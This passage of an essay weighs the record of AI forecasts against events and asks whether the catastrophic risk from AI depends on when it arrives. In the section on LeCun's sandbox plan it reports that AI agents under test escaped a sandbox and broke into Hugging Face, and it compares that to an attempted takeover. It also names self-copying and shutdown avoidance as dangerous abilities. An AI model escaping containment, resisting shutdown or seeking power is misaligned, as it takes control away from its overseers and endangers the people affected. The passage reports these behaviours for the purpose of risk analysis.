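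Some famous predictions from the period are unreliable evidence. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the journalist made other mistakes, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald". But Minsky did write in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation.

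Most of his colleagues published no date, and the sceptics among them probably had less reason to. A 1972 survey of more than sixty British and American computer scientists is a better guide to ordinary opinion. About 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The first two groups were wrong, since no such machine existed by 2022, but the third may still be right. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* concludes that these researchers were not substantially more optimistic than those in modern surveys.

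AI researchers have not promised human-level AI continuously. Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect after about 1973, and people who collected old predictions found only three published between 1971 and 1992. He thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial expert systems. Senior researchers warned at a 1984 panel that exaggerated expectations might bring on an "AI winter".

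### Armstrong and Sotala's study

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for patterns in 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the 50% year if there was one and the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. (By this rule, Bengio's 5 to 20 years from 2023 would become 2035.)

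The study's most quoted result is that predictors favour dates about twenty years ahead. Of the 62 predictions it attributes to experts, 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). Armstrong and Sotala also looked at 15 predictions that had already failed and found a similar spread. They concluded that experts' dates were no more accurate than other people's. They had expected this, because experts tend to do well when they quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts human-level AI may wait decades to find out.

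They rejected another popular theory, that predictors place AI just before their own deaths so that it can save them. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The study's division of forecasters into experts and non-experts was wrong. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public dataset had no column separating the two groups. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each person reached their prediction, in which "expert authority" meant an appeal to expert intuition. As a result, some people, including Good, Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong produced new figures from a revised classification.

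| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

After the correction, the groups look quite different. People who had chosen to work on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to predict that it was 10 to 25 years away. Armstrong warned that the data were extremely sparse, but thought every group except the last still favoured that period. Sarma and colleagues repeated the original finding about experts in 2026, despite the correction.

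The comparison with failed predictions is also flawed because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed. The 15 failures therefore could not include a prediction of AI in 2050. AI Impacts adds that comparing failed predictions with all predictions differs from comparing old ones with new ones. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the six predictions made before 1980 probably did put AI sooner than those made afterward.

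The collection is also a poor sample of what researchers thought. Muehlhauser examined 65 individual forecasts from it and found that 46 came from three sources: a handful of early AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. People who make public statements may differ from those who don't. In a rough comparison, AI Impacts found that survey respondents gave dates up to two decades later than similar people who made public statements.

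People who make public predictions, at least, do tend to say that human-level AI is "about twenty years" away, but this habit gives limited reason to reject any particular prediction. Twenty-year forecasts made in 1960 and 2010 cannot both be right, but either one could have been. The habit mostly shows that such a forecast needs better support than the forecaster's expertise.

### Recent forecasts that were too slow

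In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They made their last changes to their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to be settled, out of 172. The AI questions it scores include three on benchmarks and one on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

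| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. Language models improved faster than expected, which probably explains most of each result, so the four results are not independent. The experts' real advantage is therefore closer to the ratio for one question than to the figure of about 65 to 1 that multiplying the four ratios would give if the results were independent.

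Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, so the experts' advantage also disappears there. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or another that assumed no change. Both rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The record therefore gives more support to a trend line than to any one person's judgement on near-term questions about AI.

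#### Todd's comparison

Forecasters who had used ChatGPT still underestimated how fast AI would progress. In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of events with forecasts by several groups and his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that experts had underestimated it less. Mostly, only AI company leaders had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Some of the forecasts he checked came from the Forecasting Research Institute's later expert panel, which he joined in August 2025.

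| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
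| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

On LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd's forecast was well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, yet AI scored more than twice what he predicted, a year early. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may instead prove too high. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

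The biggest miss was in mathematics. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers in December 2024, their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by December 2027. In September 2026, AI appeared to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, although mathematicians may take years to confirm the result. Armstrong and Sotala had used another of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, to illustrate how hard it is to predict when someone will have an insight. They were right about the difficulty, but such predictions can be too late as well as too early.

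Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. He didn't know in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought too much in terms of percentage points gained. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to about 20%, not 12%. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave a similar warning in 1963. He said that people extend the past in a straight line although technology tends to grow exponentially, so their predictions are usually too conservative.

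The forecasts for 2025 reviewed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* were fairly accurate, though the two larger misses again underestimated progress. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also about right for RE-Bench, METR's set of research problems. It was 20 points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and about 13 points too low for OSWorld, which involves simple tasks on a computer.

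#### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is one of the few accounts of an early intelligence explosion that are detailed enough to check against events. By July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo had graded their own scenario and put progress at about 75% of its pace. Todd, citing a later update from their group, gives 70% to 90% and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. But it underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

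If events from the scenario's publication in April 2025 onward move at 70% to 90% of its pace, something it placed at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. That calculation assumes the scenario's most disputed claim, that automated researchers will produce superhuman AI within months. So far the group has graded test scores, revenue and similar measures from before the intelligence explosion, and accurate forecasts of these would not establish that claim.

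Kokotajlo used to expect AGI much later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* estimates that his median in 2018 was around 2070, based on the 30% chance he then gave to human-machine parity by 2040. His good record since 2025 therefore covers only the latest of several quite different views he has held.

### Company leaders' failed predictions

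A very different impression comes from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that collects what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By 4 September 2026 it had graded five of its eleven forecasts, and only one had come true. That was AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Paul Christiano, that AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025. The four failures were:

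- Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025.
- Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them.

The site's grades deserve some caution because its operator is anonymous and uses AI models to check at least some of them. The grade for Musk's forecast takes little expertise to check, because at the end of 2025 plenty of people could still do intellectual work that no AI system could.

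The other forecasts listed as failures differ in how clearly they failed. Amodei may have been a little early. Anthropic's own figure for May 2026, above 80%, is close to his, but it covers only one company, which has an unusual interest in using AI. The site judged Hinton by employment, and the number of American radiologists grew by about 17% between 2014 and 2023. But he had predicted what the software would be able to do, and hospitals might keep hiring radiologists even if software read scans better than they did. Whether Altman was right depends almost entirely on what "join the workforce" means.

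Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to eighteen. This correction fits Amodei's forecast reasonably well. Nobody can tell yet whether it fits Musk's, because AI smarter than any human has still not arrived. His forecast is already nearly a year late and could end up being two years late or fifty years late.

### How the choice of forecasts changes the verdict

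AI Forecast Ledger gives the impression that people exaggerate AI, while the tournament results give the impression that they underrate it. Both impressions can be accurate about the forecasts they cover, because the forecasts were selected differently. A collection of well-publicised predictions will contain bold ones, since few people remember a forecast that next year will be much like this year. In a tournament, the organisers choose the questions and every participant has to answer them, including people who would never have made a prediction on their own.

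Forecasters' errors have also varied by subject. According to an analysis that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published in July 2023, forecasters in a tournament on the Metaculus website had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, measures of research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the participants who underestimated progress in AI overestimated progress in green technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 32 times the true amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

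Averaging over many forecasts can hide errors in individual ones. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and judged that, overall, the experts had got the pace "just right". Some milestones could still have come well before their predicted dates and others well after. By 2026, the mathematics forecast from a newer edition of the survey looked wrong by decades.

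For forecasts of human-level AI itself, the choice is hardly a choice at all, because timing decides which ones anybody can score. Let $D$ be the year by which a forecaster expects it. As long as it has not arrived, there are only two kinds of forecast:

$$D < \text{today: failed} \qquad\qquad D > \text{today: undecided}$$

Human-level AI has not arrived, so every forecast whose date has passed was too early. This would be true even if most forecasters expected AI too late. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human-level AI arrives in 2032, and that out of 100 forecasters 10 had expected it by 2025 and 90 had expected it after 2050. In 2026 we would know only that the first 10 were wrong, and we would not learn that the other 90 were too late until AI arrived in 2032. We would therefore expect to see failures like Simon's and the 15 in Armstrong and Sotala's study in 2026 whether or not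 forecasters generally expect AI too soon.

Forecasts about benchmarks can be shown to be too early or too late, because AI has already passed many benchmarks. But benchmarks tend to use tasks that a computer can grade, and AI companies train their models to do well on such tasks. If AI improves faster on these tasks than on others, benchmark results will make forecasters seem to underestimate overall AI progress more than they do.

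### Dated claims from the Munk Debate

LeCun and Tegmark each mentioned deadlines to Griffiths in June 2023. LeCun bet that language models of the then-current design would disappear by June 2028. He told The Hub that developers would replace them with systems that were easier to control and could reason and plan. As of late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic still build their leading products around large language models, so that would have to change very quickly for him to win.

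LeCun was partly right. Developers did want systems that could reason, but they achieved much of this with reasoning models, which keep the design he expected them to drop. The wording of the bet may also cause an argument in 2028. If "disappear" means that nobody uses such models, a single surviving chatbot would make him lose, but he has a better chance if it means that none of the best systems uses the design. He has since given a rough date for human-level AI as well. In an October 2024 post cited by Sarma and colleagues, he said that reaching it would take "several years if not a decade", so 2034 would be a fair time to check.

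Tegmark said that some people expected superhuman intelligence within two years, a deadline that passed in June 2025 without their being proved right. He named none of them and was not giving his own forecast, so the error should not count against any particular forecaster. But he used their view as evidence, going on to call the matter "very imminent" and to say that companies could not have another ten years to do as they liked. The two-year forecasts turned out to be poor support for calling it imminent.

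Mitchell's statement that AI would not replace every aspect of human work "in any near future" cannot be scored. One common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is

$$(p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave and $o$ is 1 if the event happened by the deadline and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The superforecasters' 2.3% for the olympiad gold gives 0.95, which is close to the worst possible result. To score Mitchell in this way, we would need to invent both the probability and the deadline. A forecaster who avoids numbers can't have a bad record of this kind, but can't have a good one either, which makes it hard to compare her judgement with Bengio's or Todd's.

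### Whether accuracy on benchmarks carries over to dates

People who expected fast progress have forecast more accurately on recent questions, and many of them also expect superhuman AI soon. Their record is a reason to trust those dates only to the extent that the recent results would be surprising if superhuman AI were still a long way off.

Suppose someone gives superhuman AI a 20% chance of arriving before 2030, and thinks benchmark scores as high as those of 2026 had an 80% chance of occurring if it does. Suppose they also think such scores had a 50% chance of occurring even if it arrives later or never. (These numbers are invented.) After seeing the scores, the chance of arrival before 2030 should be

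$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 0.29$$

That is a modest rise, but if the scores had only a 20% chance of occurring given late arrival, the answer would be 50%. Mitchell would choose something like the first assumption, since she thinks machines can do very well on tests without general intelligence. Kokotajlo would presumably choose something closer to the second. The benchmark results can't show which of them is right, because both expect high scores.

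The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants with the most and least accurate short-range forecasts gave similar estimates of existential risk by 2100, with correlations close to zero. The finding concerns risk more than dates, and it covers only 38 questions on mixed subjects. Sarma and colleagues argue more directly that a person can be good at predicting whether AI will score above 90% on a test next year and still be bad at predicting human-level AI, which is further away and harder to define.

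Superhuman AI has not arrived, so no forecast of its date could have come true yet. The two-year record gives us good reason to expect more fast progress on benchmarks and to doubt anyone who was confident that progress would stop, but much weaker reason to prefer a forecast of 2028 to one of 2045.

One question from the 2022 tournament, whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, comes closer to the real disagreement. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 if he doesn't, which is barely any evidence.

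## Whether the catastrophic risk depends on the date

The speakers in Toronto spent much of their time on when machines might outthink people, although the motion asked only whether AI research poses a threat. Three questions are easy to run together in this debate:

- Would superhuman AI be dangerous?
- When might it arrive?
- When should people act?

A person can consistently believe that AI poses a catastrophic risk, that superhuman AI will probably arrive after 2060, and that work on the risk should start now. Someone else can expect superhuman AI next year and see no danger in it. In *Munk AI debate*, Byrnes treated the size of the risk and the policy response as separate questions. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years above 10%, but he was weakly against a recently proposed ban on training very large models. He compared this to thinking alcoholism is a big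 problem without wanting Prohibition back.

### Danger without a date

Byrnes gives the example of a meteor due to hit Earth in 2123. Nearly everyone alive in 2023 would be dead before it hit, but people would still call it an existential threat. The date would affect how people respond, since a century leaves time to build something that could push the meteor off course, but it wouldn't change whether the impact could kill everyone.

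The meteor comparison is less helpful on whether AI is dangerous. Astronomers can work out from a meteor's size and speed how much damage it would do, but researchers disagree about what superhuman AI would do. One of Byrnes's readers added that people would believe in the meteor because several space agencies would calculate its path separately and publish their results. AI forecasting has no independent groups with that kind of standing.

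Stuart Russell has long used a different comparison, which works even for someone who is unsure about the danger. An advanced alien civilisation sends a message that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity answers with an out-of-office reply. Nobody knows whether the aliens are hostile, but the reply is still absurd, because a more intelligent species might have power over us and we might need decades to decide how to deal with it.

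LeCun would probably object that AI, unlike the aliens, will arrive only if people build it. He told The Hub that engineers won't build superhuman AI if they can't make it safe. Tegmark was much less confident that people would hold back. He said researchers had warned for years against connecting powerful AI to the internet or teaching it to write code, but companies under commercial pressure had already done both.

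Bengio's argument that work should start now, whether superhuman AI is three years away or thirty, holds only if preparation takes a long time. If six months were enough and AI were thirty years away, the work could wait 29 years. Nobody knows how long preparation would take, but that uncertainty favours an early start. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in 10 years or in 30, and preparation is equally likely to take 5 years or 25. People who start now fail in one case out of four, when AI comes early and the work is slow. If they wait ten years, they fail in three cases out of four.

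### The case that dates matter

#### Turbojets in 1930

LeCun told The Hub that AI safety is "just another engineering problem". He said nobody has yet invented the design that will lead to human-level AI, so demanding safety now is "like asking for turbojets to be safe in 1930". Frank Whittle filed his patent for a turbojet in January of that year, but the first engines didn't run until 1937, so there was no working engine to inspect in 1930. LeCun expects AI engineers to start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and make them smarter step by step. As an example of restraint, he said engineers gave up the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s because they were too dangerous.

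If LeCun is right, safety work on an unknown design could be mostly wasted, so the date matters a great deal. But engineers made jets safe partly by studying crashes. A crash kills the people on board and perhaps some on the ground, but the industry can still learn from it. Losing control of superhuman AI might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

LeCun's step-by-step plan is supposed to keep every failure small enough to survive, which requires the sandbox to contain the AI. In July 2026, a sandbox failed to contain AI agents that OpenAI was testing, and they broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.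 LeCun could reply that people noticed and contained the agents, so engineers learned from a survivable failure, as he predicted.

LeCun's comparison also stops working once there is an engine to test. If large language models lead to human-level AI, engineers have had the equivalent of that engine for several years. LeCun thinks they are the wrong design, so in his view the equivalent may not exist yet.

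Byrnes noticed that LeCun takes safety work for granted when he estimates that the risk is low. An outside observer can say that fires rarely spread through a city, but the fire chief thinks about them spreading all the time, and the chief's work is part of the reason they rarely do. So LeCun and Bengio could agree on what engineers should do and still give very different answers when asked whether AI is a threat.

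#### Waiting for better information

Waiting can be sensible even when a danger is real, because people may learn which precautions work. The risk of waiting a year is roughly the chance that superhuman AI arrives in that year multiplied by the chance that an unprepared world then suffers a catastrophe. If the second chance is 5%, someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of arrival next year faces a 1-in-100 risk of catastrophe by waiting. For someone who puts the chance of arrival at 0.1%, the risk is 1 in 20,000, and that person can reasonably wait and reconsider in a year. So two people who agree about the danger can disagree about acting now because they expect different dates.

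But waiting helps only if it produces answers in time to use them. Irving (2026) argues in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that they will come too late. Testers can measure whether today's models help people make weapons, but they can't observe how a system much smarter than they are would behave with real power until such a system exists. Irving puts the chance that we all die because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, though his argument about timing doesn't depend on a probability that high.

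#### The cost of early rules

Sarma and colleagues list several ways that rules introduced too early can do harm. Compliance costs favour large companies over startups. Restrictions on freely shared models could concentrate power in a few laboratories, and badly drafted rules could hold back AI tools that defend computer networks. Researchers may also drop promising ideas, and the lost discoveries can't be counted. Because these harms are spread out and slow to appear, officials can easily give them too little weight compared with a vivid disaster.

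In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulation. She expects that badly designed rules would mostly slow AI down by accident, which she considers fairly harmless. She also thinks a society that stopped developing AI would probably not forget about something so valuable.

Whether she is right depends on how large the risk is. Suppose delaying advanced AI by a year causes a million deaths because new medicines come later (an invented figure). With about 8 billion people alive, the delay prevents more deaths than it causes if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. That reduction is less than a thousandth of the total risk for someone who puts it at 20%, but an eighth for someone who puts it at 0.1%, which is a lot to expect from one year. The over-regulation argument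 is therefore much stronger for people who think the danger is small, even if they expect superhuman AI soon.

#### Distraction from present harms

According to Byrnes, Mitchell said in both her opening and closing statements that even discussing AI as a possible existential risk was a dangerous distraction from immediate problems such as misinformation and bias. She told The Hub that such extreme scenarios could distort how people think about AI and might deprive humanity of some of AI's benefits. She also called it "great marketing" for a company to say that its AI is powerful enough to destroy humanity.

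Her case is stronger if superhuman AI arrives late. If it is a century away, a regulator who spends this year on biased hiring software loses little by leaving the risk of extinction to a successor.

Byrnes answered that by this logic everything distracts from everything else, so climate change distracts from obesity. He also saw some overlap between the problems, because large trained models are hard to inspect, which makes both social media algorithms and future AI harder to control. His most important reply was that the argument depends on the risk being negligible. If AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction within 50 years, it deserves attention even if other serious problems then get less.

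One of Byrnes's readers thought his argument gave too little weight to priorities. The reader said that a government would be making a mistake if it spent billions to rescue one man from Mars while neglecting cheaper ways to save lives. Byrnes favoured setting priorities, but he doubted that Mitchell was trying to rank problems, which would require estimating how likely the catastrophe is and how much good extra work on it would do.

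### Multiplying the two chances

The risk that superhuman AI arrives by a given year and leads to catastrophe is the product of two numbers:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{arrival by that year}) \times P(\text{catastrophe given arrival})$$

(The catastrophe might come some years after the arrival, so the harm itself could fall later than the year in the formula.)

Suppose somebody wants to dismiss the risk purely because superhuman AI is far off. They need a level below which they would ignore it. One in 10,000 is a reasonable choice, since it is close to an American's chance of dying in a road accident in a given year. If the chance of catastrophe given arrival is 5%, then

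$$P(\text{arrival}) < \frac{0.0001}{0.05} = 0.002$$

They must put the chance that superhuman AI will arrive by the chosen year below 0.2%. The table gives the highest chance they could accept under other assumptions.

| Chance of catastrophe given arrival | To keep the risk below 1 in 10,000 | To keep the risk below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 0.2% | 2% |
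| 20% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0.02% | 0.2% |

Few people who forecast AI are nearly that sure about the next few decades. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, who are among the forecasters expecting AGI later, gave it about a 20% chance by 2039. If the AGI they had in mind were as dangerous as superhuman AI, a 5% chance of catastrophe if it arrived would make the overall risk 1%, a hundred times the lower limit. Almost anyone who dismisses the risk for the next few decades must therefore think that superhuman AI would probably be safe. As the first row shows, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can accept a 10% chance of arrival and stay within the lower limit.

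People who agree on when superhuman AI will arrive can also disagree widely about the risk. Two forecasters might both give it a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, but one might think it would then have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other 0.2%. Their overall risk estimates would be 10% and 0.1%, a hundredfold difference. Disagreements about dates rarely make that much difference. If two forecasters agreed on the chance of catastrophe after arrival, but one put the chance of arrival at 5% and the other at 95%, their overall estimates would differ by a factor of only 19.

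*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists published estimates of the danger ranging from 0% for LeCun, through about 50% for Hinton and Christiano, to almost 100% for Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Altman, Amodei and Musk have mentioned roughly 10% to 25% while their companies continue to develop AI. Not all of these people were estimating the same thing. For example, Christiano's more recent figure of about 50% is the chance of an AI takeover if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and he hopes the world will do better.

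In an interview with Shapira, *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the commentator Prakash Narayanan (not Arvind Narayanan of Princeton) said that he expects AI to start improving itself within a year and that it may already be smarter than any individual person. He nevertheless puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero", because somebody has to pay for every data centre and he expects competition to stop any one AI from taking over. Yet he also sees a 5% chance that every human body will be discarded for a silicon one by 2050. Many people would call that a catastrophe, so estimates of the risk can be compared only if they define catastrophe the same way.

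#### When a later date makes AI safer

The multiplication so far treats the danger as the same whenever superhuman AI arrives. It may be lower if people have more time to prepare, in which case the total has to be added up over the possible dates:

$$\text{risk} = \sum_t P(\text{arrival in year } t) \times P(\text{catastrophe given arrival in year } t)$$

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if superhuman AI arrives within ten years and 5% if it arrives later. A forecaster who is 90% sure it will arrive within ten years would put the total risk at 18.5%, while one who sees only a 10% chance of that would put it at 6.5%. Their estimates of the total risk differ less than threefold, even though their estimates of early arrival differ ninefold. The lower total also depends on people using the extra years well. If everyone waits because the danger seems remote, the chance of catastrophe could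 still be 20% when superhuman AI arrives.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harms

An argument that multiplies a small chance by an enormous loss can seem to justify anything. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward in return. However little you trust the stranger, a large enough reward makes handing it over look like a good bet.

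Readers debated this in the comments on Byrnes's article. One calculated that a 0.0001% chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and argued that anyone who says everything will be fine therefore needs very good evidence. The same reader asked whether any honest technologist would bet their life that AGI wasn't coming soon. Another replied that this came too close to Pascal's mugging. In discussing budgets, Sarma and colleagues similarly object that people can defend every extra safety measure by pointing to a remote catastrophe.

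The objection is right about arguments that rest only on "you can't rule it out". But multiplying the probability by the number of lives at stake doesn't justify unlimited spending if we count only people alive today. A policy that removed 1% of that 0.0001% risk would save 80 expected lives. At a cost of $1 billion, this is $12.5 million per life, close to what US transport officials consider worth spending to prevent a death. At $100 billion, it would be a terrible use of money. The limit disappears if we also count the trillions of people who might live in the future, as some philosophers do.

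Most of the probabilities in this dispute are also much larger than 0.0001%. A 20% chance that the AI arrives and a 5% chance that it then causes a catastrophe give a 1% chance of catastrophe, and people routinely buy insurance against less likely losses. The numbers might still be badly wrong, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but that is a different objection from the claim that they are too small to matter.

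### What separates sceptical and concerned forecasters

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who disagree about AI risk could find out why. According to its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, it recruited eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts in the subject) and eleven experts who were concerned about AI. People in the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended the concerned experts.

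For eight weeks the two groups read, argued online and talked on video calls. They looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would largely be known by 2030 and would do the most to change their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
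|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes at least one of several severe harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups barely converged, though each understood the other's case and could summarise it well. Many participants who changed their forecasts didn't credit the arguments they had heard. Rosenberg (2025) later reported the project in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, published in *Risk Analysis*.

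#### Whether they disagreed about dates

The institute defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people at intellectual work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Both groups thought it would very probably arrive this century. Dividing each group's final risk estimate by its chance of powerful AI gives an implied chance of catastrophe given arrival:

$$\text{sceptics: } \frac{0.12\%}{0.90} \approx 0.13\% \qquad\qquad \text{concerned: } \frac{20\%}{0.88} \approx 23\%$$

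The figures differ by a factor of about 170, although the chances of arrival are almost the same. The division is rough because it combines medians from separate questions. This evidence suggests that the groups' disagreement was almost entirely about danger.

The last row of the table seems to point the other way, with the two groups 405 years apart on when AI will replace humans as the main force in the world. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. They could therefore accept human-level AI this century while placing AI that could overrule humanity many centuries away. Whether this counts as a disagreement about dates or about danger depends on whether we are dating human-level AI or AI that could overrule humanity. The institute considers the long gap that sceptics expect between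 the two a question for further research.

Over a thousand years the groups' estimates were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group, but that question counted a major fall in population and very low human well-being as well as existential catastrophe. The concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly. If the sceptics had spread their 30% completely evenly, about 2% would fall before 2100, far above their 0.12% for existential catastrophe. Either they expected the danger to start low and grow, or they mostly had in mind harms short of existential catastrophe.

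The institute lists four main sources of disagreement: how long AI will take to far surpass people in every relevant domain, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The date is therefore part of the dispute, but sceptics who came to accept an earlier one could still disagree about the other three.

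#### How little the next few years would settle

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points separating the median pair of participants. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, which take up much of the public argument, were not strong cruxes.

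An invented pair of forecasters shows why a relevant discovery can leave most of a disagreement in place.

| | Sceptic | Concerned forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find the dangerous abilities | 10% | 50% |
| Risk by 2100 if they find them | 0.66% | 26% |
| Risk by 2100 if they don't | 0.06% | 14% |
| Risk by 2100 before anyone knows | 0.12% | 20% |

The discovery would raise the sceptic's estimate more than fivefold. But the concerned forecaster's estimate would rise too, and the gap between them would grow from about 20 points to 25. Without the discovery, the gap would shrink to 14 points, which is still large. Even good evidence by 2030 may not settle the matter, which weakens the case for waiting until the evidence does.

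The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants cared most about alignment research, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would shift their views. The Hugging Face break-in is at least close to that kind of demonstration, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

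The groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started with the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and expected similar trouble for us once AI is much more capable than we are. It also put more trust in arguments with many steps. One reader of the institute's summary defended this by saying that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain it at length. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record is a very bad sign. The second reader's objection is reasonable, although superforecasters did poorly on AI questions in the institute's 2022 tournament.

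In that larger tournament, too, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views, even though participants had four months and incentives to share their best arguments (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run threat from AI.

#### What experts have read

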